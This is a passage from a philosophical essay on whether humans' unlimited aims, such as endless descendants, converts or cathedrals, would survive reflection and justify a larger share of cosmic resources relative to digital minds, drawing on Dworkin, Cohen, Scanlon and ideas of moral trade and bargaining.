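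It's also fair to ask why aims should have to pass any such test, as David Enoch does with the example of a watch. We check a watch's battery because the watch is supposed to track the time, but if its reading *made* it noon, we would have no reason to check. Similarly, if wanting something is what makes it good for a person, it's unclear why informed wants should count for more than the ones they have. Sobel (2009) replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that information shows people what they would actually be getting. People who test ice cream clean their palates between flavours for much the same reason. This justifies correcting someone's false picture of owning a galaxy, but it doesn't obviously justify making them calmer, cleverer or more sympathetic before counting their wants.

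### What might make the aims fade

Religious missions are the most vulnerable to new facts, because religions that demand exclusive loyalty contradict one another, so at most one can be right. If full information settled which one, if any, was true, it would remove the reason for nearly all missions that seek as many believers as possible. Believers needn't object to relying on full information, since they expect it to confirm their faith. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who agree to consult what everyone would want if they knew more, because they assume that better-informed people would embrace Islam.

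But facts may not settle whether people would keep these aims. Shemmer discusses a person whose informed self converts to a religion, though the evidence only permits the conversion and doesn't require it. The informed self would like the original person to convert too, but the original person can reasonably refuse. A missionary's informed self could likewise lose their faith without the evidence requiring it, and then neither the missionary nor the informed self would have made a mistake.

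People can also keep a wish after losing the belief that produced it. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. After he learns that such beings are a myth, his wish to be free of hatred grows stronger. A missionary who stopped believing might still want people to be kind, but would have no reason to keep counting baptisms.

Evolution probably explains why people want children and rank. Ancestors who loved their children raised more of them, and those with high rank had better access to food and mates. But this doesn't explain the *unlimited* wish for descendants very well. If most men had that wish, sperm clinics could charge donors instead of paying them. The wish isn't unknown, since a few men have fathered hundreds of children by donating. An informed person would also know that, as long as their descendants marry outside the family,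 someone ten generations later would carry on average about a thousandth of their genes, and quite possibly none. Many people would find it hard to care more about the ten-billionth such descendant than about anyone else.

Even if evolution explains an aim, it doesn't follow that anyone should give it up, since evolution also explains why people love their children and hate pain. Yudkowsky argues more generally that everything people say about morality has a physical cause, and that this "does not devalue" what they say. The explanation should matter in two cases.

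An aim may not survive reflection if it rests on a belief that people would have held whether or not it was true. The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that this is a problem for anyone who thinks there are moral facts independent of human attitudes, because natural selection favoured whatever values helped our ancestors reproduce. Someone who thinks humans objectively deserve to rule over digital minds should therefore worry that his ancestors would have thought the same about their own tribe. The argument doesn't apply to someone who wants humans to rule without claiming that they deserve to, because his aim doesn't rest on such a belief.

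In the other case, people disown the motive once they see it. Carlsmith gives the example of Betty, who feels passionately about a cause but would drop it if she realized she was only trying to impress her friend Beatrice. Some people who want their family to outnumber the neighbours', or their species to outrank digital minds, would presumably be embarrassed by their motive too, though others would be proud of it.

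People also adapt to limits, so they might stop wanting galaxies after living without them for a while. But this is different from rejecting the want after reflection. The philosopher Jon Elster compared losing a want through adaptation to the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they're sour. We could tell the difference by offering distant stars to humans under (C) who had stopped caring about them. If they turned the stars down, that would be good evidence that the aim had faded. If they gladly accepted, they had only learned not to think about it. People also come to want more when they have more, as Bostrom's medieval peasant would after a year among full fridges.

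### What might make them stay or spread

Bernard Williams argued that people have *ground projects*, which give them a reason to go on living. If a composer's life is organized around her music, we can't expect her to weigh it impartially against everyone else's interests and give it up if theirs outweigh it, because without music she may not care about having a future. So someone who had devoted their life to building cathedrals would probably still want to build them after reflection.

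But this shows only that projects last, and a lasting project needn't be unlimited. The composer needs more music to write, and (C) would provide that for longer than anyone has ever lived. Williams also doubted that one person's projects could last forever. In a 1973 essay he discussed Elina Makropulos, a woman in a Karel Čapek play who has been 42 for three hundred years and is bored with everything. Williams thought that anybody with a fixed character would end up like her. If he was right, (C) would give most people more than enough for their own projects. His argument has less force for aims that concern other people's lives, since the people a missionary hopes to save would still need saving if the missionary got bored.

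Reflection can strengthen such aims. Many people who would pay no more to save 200,000 birds than 2,000 would probably be troubled to notice this. They could become consistent by caring a hundred times as much about the larger number, and anyone who did this for every large number would have a linear aim. Vivid information can have the same effect. Carlsmith imagines a man called Denny who is inclined to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, but would give the money to a malaria charity if he clearly pictured the lives it would save. Vividness might also weaken some aims, since people who want to collect galaxies might lose interest if they clearly pictured owning the millionth one.

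But consistency doesn't always lead to the more demanding answer. Another of Carlsmith's characters, Giovanni, thinks it's wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit. He also thinks it's fine to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that there's no important difference between the two cases. If he had to give up one of these beliefs, he would decide that there is a difference. The person who wants to save birds could likewise decide that they had never cared about the number of birds saved.

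Wealth may also bring out aims that people now keep to themselves. Forethought points out that people with unusual moral views face disapproval and find it harder to trade and cooperate. Its example is the Mormon Church. The church's president announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890 after heavy pressure from the US government, and most of its members now disapprove of the practice. Communities with their own stars would need their neighbours' approval much less.

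Patient people might come to own most of the human share even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and earn 2% a year on it, but one saves all its earnings while the other spends half. After 500 years the first family is about 138 times as rich. Forethought thinks that free choices about saving could therefore favour people who don't discount the future, which would include many with linear aims. It adds that patient people may be selfish or misguided, and that the big decisions may come too soon for patience to matter. Differences in saving also only affect how much of the human share goes to people who already want a lot, not what anybody would want on reflection.

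Reflection could also drive people apart. Forethought compares people today to walkers who have gone only ten metres from the same starting point. Two walkers whose directions differ by ten degrees are less than two metres apart at that stage, but more than 17 miles apart after a hundred miles. So people's agreement now on the value of health and wealth doesn't mean they would agree later, especially as both are useful for almost any aim. With advanced AI, each person could run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years, and people who modified their own minds could diverge even more.

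A moral truth, if there is one, wouldn't necessarily lead people whose views have diverged to agree again. Forethought suspects that it would strike most people as alien, and that they might avoid learning it or learn it and carry on as before. If there is no moral truth, two people who both become utilitarians may still disagree about which experiences are best without either being mistaken.

This makes it very likely that somebody would keep an unlimited aim, but it is much harder to guess how many people would. Suppose 5% of eight billion people, or 400 million, now have a purely linear aim, and reflection removes it from four-fifths of them, leaving 80 million. If reflection also gives such an aim to 5% of the other 7.6 billion, it adds 380 million, for a total of 460 million. Reflection could therefore increase the number of people with unlimited aims even if it removed most of the existing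 ones, because so many people start without one.

### Becoming impartial

Some people would keep a linear aim but stop caring whether humans hold the resources. Forethought describes someone who is choosing a birthday present for their partner and suspects that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they could no longer justify giving their partner's interests special importance. A person who changed in the same way about their species would still want as many good lives as possible but would no longer object to (C).

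Even a slight change in aims could reverse a preference for policy (A), which gives humans everything. Suppose a woman who values good lives in proportion to their number decides that a digital life is worth a billionth as much as a human one. On Bostrom and colleagues' figures, the digital minds under (C) are then worth about 10^49 human lives to her, whereas (A) offers 10^35. To keep preferring (A), she has to think that a digital life is worth practically nothing, or that after a certain number additional digital lives stop mattering while additional human ones don't. Becoming even this slightly impartial is probably the most important effect reflection could have on ethical aims.

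Williams would have resisted the wider move to impartiality. He considered a man who can save either his wife or a stranger, and who saves his wife after working out that morality permits it in such cases. Williams said this man has had "one thought too many". If Williams is right, some loyalties don't need an impartial justification, and people needn't give them up when they can't find one. Loyalty to humanity is less like loyalty to a wife, because almost all humans are strangers to us, but people do feel it, and they may still feel it after reflection.

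### People who decline to reflect

Many people wouldn't want to go through this kind of reflection. Forethought suspects that most people today would find the idea of reflecting on what is good confusing, expect it not to change their views, or regard their idealized self as "an undesirably alien creature". Others might accept reflection only if it took their religion or their concern for biological humans as a fixed starting point. Politicians do something similar when they choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them only how to put it into practice.

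Somebody then has to decide which version of these people counts. Digital minds, or humans who want to settle quickly, would benefit from claiming that believers and empire-builders would be content with less if they thought harder. Yudkowsky's rule for dealings between humans is a good safeguard against this. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should trust a politician who claims to follow that person's deeper wishes while the person protests. Yudkowsky allows exceptions for parents and children, and doesn't think the rule works for a genie that could grant a fatal wish. Shemmer suggests the weaker condition that someone the person has good reason to trust must be able to see why the advice makes sense.

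These rules allow us to correct small mistakes that people would readily admit, such as a false belief about how many descendants they could have, but not to overrule a missionary because of what he might think after a million years. Forethought compares explaining such a change of mind to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

However, if unlimited aims brought people a larger share, taking them at their word would give anyone with such an aim a reason to avoid thoughts that might weaken it. An agreement could reduce this incentive by leaving some decisions open until people have had time to think, as Yudkowsky recommends when nobody can predict what they will want.

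### Changing what people want

With good enough technology, people could change their wants to fit a small share, and for some this would be a real solution. A man who can't bear being poorer than a digital mind, and who hates this about himself, would be glad to lose his envy, much as people are glad to lose a phobia. The treatment would be a success by the standards he held before it and by those he held afterward.

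But someone who stands by their aim wouldn't want to lose it. A father whose daughter was ill wouldn't take a pill that stopped him caring about her, even if he knew he would feel wonderful afterwards, because he wants her to recover. Similarly, a missionary wants people to find God, and removing the missionary's wish doesn't help them do so.

This is true even if the altered person would be perfectly well off. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that how good a life is for someone depends on how they feel about it while living it, not on how they would have felt about it had they never lived it. By that standard, the woman who wanted a thousand galaxies of cathedrals could have an excellent life after treatment, with one cathedral and no regrets. But this doesn't answer her original complaint, which was about the cathedrals rather than her well-being.

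Raising children not to have unlimited aims is easier to defend than changing adults' aims, because it doesn't take an aim away from anybody. Parents and schools can't avoid influencing what children want. But communities with a mission would object strongly if outsiders raised their children this way, since it would end the mission within a generation.

The proposal is also strange for a defender of (C) to rely on. If it's fair to tell humans to change their wants until 0.01% of resources is enough, it's also fair to tell that to any digital mind whose claim rests on its preferences, and humans could then keep the other 99.99%.

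### Which aims would last

These are the aims that (C) would seriously frustrate if people kept them.

| Aim | Likely effect of reflection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| As many descendants as possible | Fades for most of the few people who have it | Moderate |
| Outranking digital minds | Fades where people are ashamed of it, stays where they aren't | Low |
| A civilization of the greatest possible size | Fades, or becomes a wish for more good lives | Moderate |
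| As many believers as possible | Fades for most faiths if the facts settle which is true | Fairly high on that condition, low for any particular faith |
| As many good lives as possible | Stays and may spread, but mostly becomes impartial | Moderate |
| As many good *human* lives as possible, out of loyalty to the species | Stays for some people | High that some would keep it, low on how many |

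None of these judgements rests on direct evidence. Nobody has reflected for a thousand years with full information, and what people conclude after an afternoon's thought may not be a good guide to what they would conclude after that. Confidence is highest where an aim depends on a factual claim that could turn out to be false, or where the judgement requires only a few people to keep the aim.

Premise (3) is therefore probably true of some aims, but too few for the objection to cover most religious believers or most people who value good lives. It is most likely to hold for people who are simply loyal to humans. They don't claim that human happiness is better than digital happiness or that God prefers it, so more information needn't show them that they were wrong.

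## Whether costly aims justify a larger share, and whether trade could serve them

Suppose a woman reflects for as long as she likes and still wants to fill a thousand galaxies with cathedrals. A thousand galaxies like the Milky Way contain 250 trillion stars. Policy (C), which gives humans 0.01% of all resources, would leave her with about a million stars at best, so she would clearly lose something she wanted. According to premise (4), her loss is also a reason to give humans more, which means giving digital minds less.

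### Wanting something and having a claim to it

In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) discussed a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man evidently cares more about the monument than about food. But Scanlon denied that strangers owe him as much help with the monument as with getting enough to eat, even if both would burden them equally. On Scanlon's view, the strength of the man's claim depends on what he needs the help for, and he can't strengthen it just by caring more.

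This weakens the objection, because (C) gives people enough to eat many times over and the woman lacks only the monument. But Scanlon allowed that the builder may have some claim, so perhaps the woman does too. Any digital mind that needed energy to stay alive would have a stronger claim than hers, but digital minds who also wanted monuments might not.

Scanlon held that an objective standard, rather than people's preferences, should settle how urgent a need is, but he thought the reasons for using one "seem inconclusive and possibly circular". This is a bigger worry with digital minds than in ordinary politics, because our sense of what is urgent comes from creatures who can starve. A digital mind might consider a slower processor as bad as hunger, and it isn't obvious how to tell whether it would be right.

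Bruenig (2013), in *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too*, objects to calling welfare payments "aid", because he regards them as income that people are owed, like a paycheck. If it's wrong to spend income on monuments, he argues, the state should ban it for rich and poor alike. By the same reasoning, humans could build whatever they liked with their 0.01%, and digital minds could not complain of waste.

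Bruenig's point also helps the woman a little. Nobody owns the distant stars yet, so a human who asks for 1% of them isn't asking digital minds for charity. Whether digital minds would give anything up depends on what everyone's fair share was to begin with, and we can't work that out from how much it costs to build cathedrals.

### Expensive tastes and fair shares

John Rawls imagined one person who is content with milk, bread and beans, and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. A society would have to give the second person more money to make them equally satisfied. Rawls thought it needn't. In a passage quoted in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (Cohen, 1989), he says that citizens have some part in forming their own ends, so others may hold them responsible for those ends and expect them to manage. On this view, people who know that humans will have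 a small share can be expected to choose aims that fit it.

Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, gave an argument that doesn't depend on whether people choose their aims. He imagined Charles, who finds that he cares enormously about the survival of every species. The government builds a useful dam that wipes out a small fish, and Charles is so upset that only a vast sum of public money, which he could spend on lobbying, would make him as satisfied as everyone else. Dworkin thought equality didn't require paying him that sum or guaranteeing that the world will go as he hopes. Charles is entitled to an equal vote and a chance to argue his case. Officials should arguably take his disappointment into account, and if such decisions keep coming up, perhaps they should defer to him at least once.

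Most of the aims that (C) frustrates are like Charles's, because they concern how the universe should be and not just how one person's life should go. Dworkin's suggestion about deferring to him is still useful, because digital minds who make billions of decisions about where to build could decide a few of them in the cathedral party's favor.

Another of Dworkin's examples is even closer to (C). Jack believes that with all the resources in the world he could solve the riddle of the universe's origin, so he thinks his present life is only a small fraction as good as it could be. Jill, who has the same resources, thinks the riddle has no solution, and she believes her life is nearly as good as it could be. Dworkin saw no reason to transfer anything from Jill to Jack, since Jack isn't worse off just because he can imagine a much better life.

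The same reply applies to the claim that (C) fulfils a linear aim only 0.01% as well as (A), which gives humans everything. That figure is accurate, but it compares a person's share with the whole universe, which nobody was entitled to. Dworkin argued that people can reasonably regret lacking their fair share, but not lacking the life that an unfairly large share would have given them. We therefore have to know what a fair share is before we can say whether someone's disappointment counts.

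Dworkin's own answer was an equal share of resources. According to notes on his theory from Pomona College, he would auction the resources so that people with different tastes could buy different things. The woman could do quite well in such an auction if she bid for dim, distant stars that hardly anybody else wanted. But if digital minds can bid too, equal shares per head soon give humans less than (C) does. Eight billion humans make up 0.01% of a population that includes about 80 trillion digital minds. On the low estimate, that is only one digital mind for every 12,500 stars.

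Humans would get a much larger share if the auction took place early. If there were only 80 billion digital minds at the time, equal shares would give humans about 9% of all resources. Digital minds who copied themselves afterwards would have to divide their shares among the copies, much as large human families might. This seems to me a better argument for a larger human share than any based on costly aims, though digital minds created later could fairly complain that they had missed the auction.

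Cohen gives premise (4) its best support. He agrees with Dworkin that Louis, who schools himself to need old claret and plovers' eggs, shouldn't get the bigger allowance he then asks for. But he also describes Fred, who loves fishing and can afford it, and Paul, who loves photography but can't afford it and can't help hating fishing. Cohen thinks an egalitarian should subsidize Paul, who can take responsibility for loving photography and still say it's bad luck that photography costs so much. Cohen also thinks Rawls is inconsistent to give people no reward for effort yet make them bear the full cost of their tastes, since they are only partly responsible for either.

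Someone brought up in a mission to the stars may have chosen it no more than Paul chose photography. But Paul needs only a limited amount of film. If the neighbours' aims are 99% fulfilled, a person with a linear aim needs 99% of the universe to be equally fulfilled, and two people with different linear aims can't both have that much. Cohen can avoid this result because he wants equality only as far as other values allow, but those values would then have to determine almost entirely how many galaxies an unlimited aim should get.

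Another of Cohen's examples supports giving some humans a larger share. Jude is as happy as other people on less money, even after developing a taste for bullfights that requires trips to Spain. Cohen thinks Jude should get the money for the trips, but finds it reasonable for him to accept somewhat less than the normal income because he gets so much welfare out of what he has. Super-beneficiaries are extreme cases of Jude, so Cohen's reasoning suggests giving each of them less, whereas a utilitarian would give them more for the same reason. Giving them less would protect humans who need a lot to live decently, but it wouldn't do much for people who already live very well and want galaxies.

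Great works may also deserve resources whether or not anyone has a claim to them. Cohen mentions the worry that if relieving misery always came first, nothing would be left for cathedrals and other creations of "inestimable value". This is a good reason to build some cathedrals, but not a reason for humans in particular to build them, and digital minds might be better at it.

### The same rule for digital minds

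If unlimited aims justify a larger share for humans, they must also justify one for digital minds, who could have such aims in far greater numbers. Shulman and Bostrom warn that rapid copying would make digital minds' claims to support "effectively insatiable". They also imagine digital "super-achievers" who pursue ever more elaborate projects without getting tired or distracted, and minds with stronger preferences than any human has.

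It's hard to say what a superhumanly strong preference would be. Ordinary utility functions only compare one agent's preferences with each other, so comparing preferences between agents requires another rule. A rule that gives every agent an equal say would stop a digital mind's preferences from counting for more just because they are stronger, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that it might give a digital thermostat as much weight as a psychologically complex mind.

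Even with equal weights, humans would probably end up with less. Suppose society divides all resources equally among everyone with an unlimited aim. If 5% of eight billion humans have such an aim, 400 million qualify. If one in a million of 10^20 digital minds has one, 10^14 qualify. The humans would then together get 0.0004% of all resources, much less than under (C).

Cohen's distinction between choice and luck makes this worse for humans, because a digital mind doesn't choose the aims its designers give it. If unchosen costly aims justified a larger share, anyone with a cause could gain resources for it by building minds devoted to it. Society would have to restrict the building of such minds, as it might restrict births, or stop giving larger shares for costly aims. It could deny the larger shares only to digital minds, but then the justification would have to be that humans are human,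 not that their aims are costly.

Some aims probably give no one a claim to resources. Rawls held that the pleasure people take in discriminating against others, or in subjecting them to a lesser liberty, shouldn't count when deciding what is just. A man who wants to rule digital minds because he enjoys being above them seems to have an aim of this kind, and the same would apply to a digital mind who wanted to rule him.

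Giving humans more than an equal division would could still be justified. Shulman and Bostrom compare a protected human share to the support that societies already give to groups that cost a lot to look after, such as elderly and disabled people, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. That is a reasonable defence of privileges for humans, at least as a compromise. But people who are happy to pay for the Royal Family as it is would not pay for everything it might come to want.

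### What a larger minimum would cost

Bostrom and Shulman think all of humanity should have a significant slice of the benefits if things go well, and they list three possible minimums:

- everybody gets at least a fantastically good life, with the option of becoming "posthuman";
- everybody gets at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, assuming no aliens have a claim to them;
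- present-day humanity controls a significant fraction of everything, such as 10%, with broad distribution.

They call the cases for these minimums "plausible but decreasingly strong", so they consider the case for 10% the weakest. They don't base any of the three cases on aims that can never be fully satisfied.

(C) already meets the first two. A quadrillionth of the total is between 1,000 and 100,000 stars, and giving that much to each of eight billion people takes 0.0008% of the total, less than a tenth of the human share. If the roughly hundred billion people who have died also counted as equal beneficiaries, which Bostrom and Shulman regard as possible, the share would be just about used up.

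The 10% minimum is a thousand times what (C) provides. The table shows how well different human shares fulfil three kinds of human aim, compared with (A), and how good each share is on the total view, compared with giving digital minds everything. The logarithmic column uses the earlier estimate of about 10^25 lifetimes' worth of resources per person.

| Human share | Linear aim | Square-root aim | Logarithmic aim | Total view |
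|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 84% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 92% | 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 32% | 96% | 90% |

(The last column assumes that humans stay biological, so that the well-being they add is negligible beside what digital minds could have had.)

Raising humanity's share from 0.01% to 1% satisfies a linear human aim a hundred times as well, while a total utilitarian loses less than 1% of the value they had. But if each side measures the change against its own best outcome, humans gain exactly what the utilitarian loses, 0.99 percentage points. Raising the share to 10% instead moves both by 9.99 points. A judge who gave the two sides equal weight on these scales would have no reason to prefer one division to another, while a judge who compared proportional gains and losses would keep favouring humans until they had half of everything.

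The stakes look different when counted in lives. On Bostrom and colleagues' figures, a 1% share supports 10^33 biological humans instead of 10^31 and displaces about 10^56 digital minds, while a 10% share supports 10^34 humans and displaces about 10^57 digital minds.

Even 10% leaves a linear aim 90% unfulfilled. If frustration at 0.01% is a reason to give humans more, frustration at 10% is a reason to give them 20%, and the argument has no stopping point. Anyone who wants to defend 1% or 10% needs a different reason for that number.

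One such reason is that the extra resources might prevent a war. To a total utilitarian, raising humanity's share from 0.01% to 1% is as bad as a 0.99% chance of losing everything. The utilitarian should accept the larger share if it would make humans sufficiently less likely to start a ruinous war. But most humans would get so much of what they want from 0.01% that the larger share would make little difference to whether they fought.

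### Trading near for far

Humans might also get more of what they want by trading, without a larger share. The philosopher Toby Ord introduced the term *moral trade* for exchanges between people with different values that make the world better by each person's values. For example, Forethought describes Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved. Tomasik (2013) reports in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* another suggestion of Ord's, in which charities for and against gun control would both cut some of their offsetting spending and give the money to a cause they both support.

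Trade works best when the parties value different things. Forethought lists several differences that could persist in a very advanced society. Some groups might want rocky planets to live on, while others want beautiful regions left alone. Some might care more about our solar system than about distant galaxies. Some might be impatient, or more willing to bet on whether aliens have already settled a galaxy. In Forethought's example, people with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into their utopia, total utilitarians take every other galaxy, and both get nearly everything they want.

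A *stratified utopia* extends this to many layers. Everyday values get the resources that are near in space and time, and more exotic values get those far away. Earth would be much like it is now but without atrocities such as factory farming and extreme poverty. Further out, people might live for centuries or run on computers. The outermost layer might contain no minds, only matter arranged to suit ideals that nobody alive today could understand.

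A small bargaining problem shows why both sides could gain. Let x be the fraction of near resources that goes to exotic values and y the fraction of far resources that does. Everyday values score

100(1 − x) + (1 − y),

and exotic values score

x + 100y.

If each side starts with half of both resources, each scores 50.5. If they trade so that everyday values get all the near resources and exotic values get all the far ones, each scores 100, having given up something worth 0.5 to it for something worth 50. The opposite trade would leave each with a score of 1. A standard solution in bargaining theory, due to John Nash, picks the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Here that is the first trade, with a product of 49.5 × 49.5.

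An equal split is generous to humans, so suppose instead that they hold 0.01% of both the near and the far resources and have the everyday values. Digital minds with the exotic values would gain as much from 0.01% of the far resources as they would lose by giving up 1% of the near ones. By trading away their far resources, humans could therefore end up with as much as 1.01% of the near ones, which would raise their score about a hundredfold, from about 0.01 to about 1. In practice they might do even better, because their share is at least 400 times the size of the Milky Way. If digital minds didn't care about location, humans could trade distant stars one for one for the whole galaxy and use at most a 400th of their share.

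The originator of the stratified utopia gives it a probability of only about 5%, from rough estimates for four premises:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Resources go to whichever values care about them most | 75% |
| Everyday and exotic values both have a lot of influence when the division happens | 50% |
| Everyday values go on caring mainly about what is near | 45% |
| The arrangement lasts | 30% |

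Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives 5.1%. This may be too low, since whatever made one premise true might make the others more likely. On the other hand, the second premise looks doubtful under (C) if nearly all digital minds have exotic values and humans start with a ten-thousandth of all resources.

Some disagreements would remain even if all four premises were true. If one person thinks wild nature is full of terrible suffering and another thinks a managed world is torture for everyone in it, each may object to the other's world however far away it is. It would be just as hard to settle rival claims to the Temple Mount by offering the claimants distant galaxies, because they want the same site.

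The larger problem for the objection is that this kind of trade mostly benefits people who do well under (C) anyway. Somebody who loves Earth and its neighbourhood needs few stars, but the woman who wants a thousand galaxies of cathedrals has exotic values, so she is competing with digital minds for the outer layers. Bostrom and Shulman point out that total views give no extra weight to good things that happen sooner or in a particular place, so whatever influence those views have might mostly affect faraway galaxies in the distant future, which are the ones she would try to buy.

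Humans can still trade away the stars near Earth. Suppose these make up 1% of the stars in the human share, and some impatient digital minds will give a hundred distant stars for each. Trading all of them would almost double the human share, from 0.01% to about 0.02% of everything. To reach 1% this way, humans would have to get a hundred stars for every star they owned, not just the nearby ones.

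### Where bargains fail

Forethought thinks mutual gains are especially unlikely when the main parties are patient and have linear aims. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, they have less to offer each other than either has to offer Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. Annie wouldn't gain by trading Bob a temple for one of the same size.

There is an exception when the same resources can serve both aims. Forethought's example is a society whose members are both blissful and wise, which could satisfy both a hedonist and someone who values wisdom. Suppose a missionary wants as many believers as possible, digital utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and a happy digital mind that also prays is only 5% less efficient at being happy. If the missionary fills 0.01% of the universe with such minds, the utilitarians get almost as much happiness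 from it as if they owned it. In return, they could make the minds in another 0.19% into believers without losing any happiness overall, which would bring the missionary's total to 0.2%, twenty times the original share. If praying reduced a mind's happiness by only 0.1%, the total could reach 10%. These figures are upper limits, because they assume the missionary gets all the gains from the deal. So for some linear aims, compatibility with other people's aims matters more than the size of the holder's share.

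A deal may be no better than a fight when two aims can't be combined. In Tomasik's example of aims that can be partly combined, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. If each side has an even chance of winning total control, each can expect 50 points out of 100. A compromise might give each about 60, because the ecologists care most about large animals and the variety of species. A compromise between two opposed linear aims gains nothing except what a fight would have destroyed, because half the resources for certain are worth exactly as much as an even chance of getting them all.

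Some agents would rather fight than trade. Tomasik imagines one who thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. This agent would value a guaranteed half of all matter at a quarter of the maximum, but an even chance of getting all of it at half the maximum. He thinks such agents are rare.

Tomasik also argues that compromises inevitably reflect power. That could help humans if they bargained while still strong. Suppose they had a 10% chance of winning a war that would destroy half of all resources. A human with only a linear aim would then fight rather than accept less than 5%, which is 500 times what (C) offers. But most humans would be foolish to risk a 90% chance of defeat for galaxies they barely want. And winning a larger share by being dangerous wouldn't show that their aims justified it. Shulman and Bostrom say that weighting parties by their bargaining power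 comes "perilously close" to the principle that might makes right.

Bargaining early also matters because rich people are harder to satisfy. Forethought makes this point about people who get quickly diminishing returns from their first purchases but value everything after that linearly. The earlier person, whose satisfaction is ln(s) + g/1,000,000, with s spent on themselves and g on a linear aim, gains 13.8 in satisfaction by going from one unit of resources to a million. Gaining another 13.8 takes 13.8 million more units. Before people are rich, an agreement can make them much better off with very few resources, so they have good reason to sign. Once they have their first million, only the linear aim is left to bargain over. However, people who signed early would have to give up the galaxies before they had had much time to think about whether they wanted them.

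Threats could do more damage than the absence of a deal. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her resources. Even if Bob gives in and no animal suffers, he has lost resources, and Forethought notes that people with good values may be less willing to make threats themselves. If Alice carries out the threat, the harm could outweigh the good done elsewhere, even if she uses few resources. For example, if each unit used to carry out threats does a hundred times as much harm as a unit does good elsewhere, using 1% of all resources this way would outweigh the good from the other 99%. Forethought isn't sure that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would be stable.

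Enforcing any bargain across cosmic distances would be slow. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, which is 110 million light-years across. Delegates from the edge would need 55 million years to arrive as radio signals, and their decisions would take as long to get back. A faction could break the agreement and destroy the inspectors long before anyone else found out. He therefore thinks the best time to divide the universe is before the first probes leave. The parties could take separate regions, or send the same agreed mixture of values everywhere so that each faction could monitor the others locally. Both plans require minds that keep their goals for billions of years, which Tomasik thinks would be very hard to build.

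Bostrom and Shulman suggest "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce an agreement. If one side is less sophisticated, it could design the bot and let the other side inspect it, which lowers the risk of hidden tricks. That side would presumably be humans, and the method fails if they can't design a bot capable of enforcing the agreement.

### Digital minds that carry human aims

The missionary with the praying minds did well because digital minds took up the aim themselves. If 1% of digital minds used their own resources for a human aim, they would advance it about as much as raising the human share to 1% would. Whether this would satisfy the humans who hold the aim depends on exactly what they want.

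| Aim | Digital minds who could carry it | Who could accept them | Who could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many descendants as possible | Heirs | People who would count an uploaded or adopted child as family | People who want their genes to go on in living bodies |
| The greatest possible civilization | Explorers and builders | People who want the stars settled or the cathedrals built, whoever does it | People who want humans to do it |
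| As many believers as possible | Believers | Christians who think a self-aware AI could share in redemption, and Muslims who would extend the call to Islam beyond humans and jinn | People who think a machine can't have a soul |
| As many good lives as possible | Happy digital minds | Anyone who thinks such lives count | People who are sure that computers feel nothing |
| Human leadership | None | Practically nobody | Nearly everyone with this aim |

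People may find digital heirs easier to accept than the word "digital" suggests. Bostrom and Shulman think that an accurate emulation of a human brain could be conscious and that a person could survive by becoming one. A woman whose grandchildren had all uploaded themselves would probably still consider them her grandchildren. She might feel less sure about a mind that a company had designed from scratch and given her surname.

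It's also unclear whether people should design digital minds to share their desires. Shulman and Bostrom ask how we would feel about doing the same to children. Parents routinely pass on their values through teaching and scolding, but many people would object to parents who engineered an embryo so that the child would hold particular beliefs, even if the procedure were safe and available to everyone. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman say that designing an AI to have specific motivations isn't generally wrong. They add that a mind able to judge its own creation should be likely to approve of it, but that approval isn't enough, because a designer could make a miserable mind that approved anyway.

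A mind designed with a linear aim might not be miserable, but it would be another claimant who could never have enough. Designers could avoid this by giving each mind an aim it can finish. The woman who wants cathedrals without limit could have a trillion digital masons who each want to build one good cathedral and are content when it's done, rather than a digital heir who shares her linear aim.

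Believers are more difficult, because many missionaries want converts who are free to leave. About 85% of Amish children join their parents' church. If digital believers stayed at the same rate, only about a fifth would hold the faith after ten generations, assuming each generation was the same size as the last and nobody converted. Designers could prevent the loss only by taking away the freedom to leave, so missionaries who want that freedom can hope for digital believers but can't order them in advance.

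Someone whose loyalty is to biological humans can't accept any of these carriers. They would have to persuade digital minds to make room for more humans around stars outside the human share. Each human life there would displace 10^23 digital ones, so the person would need to offer something extraordinarily valuable in return.
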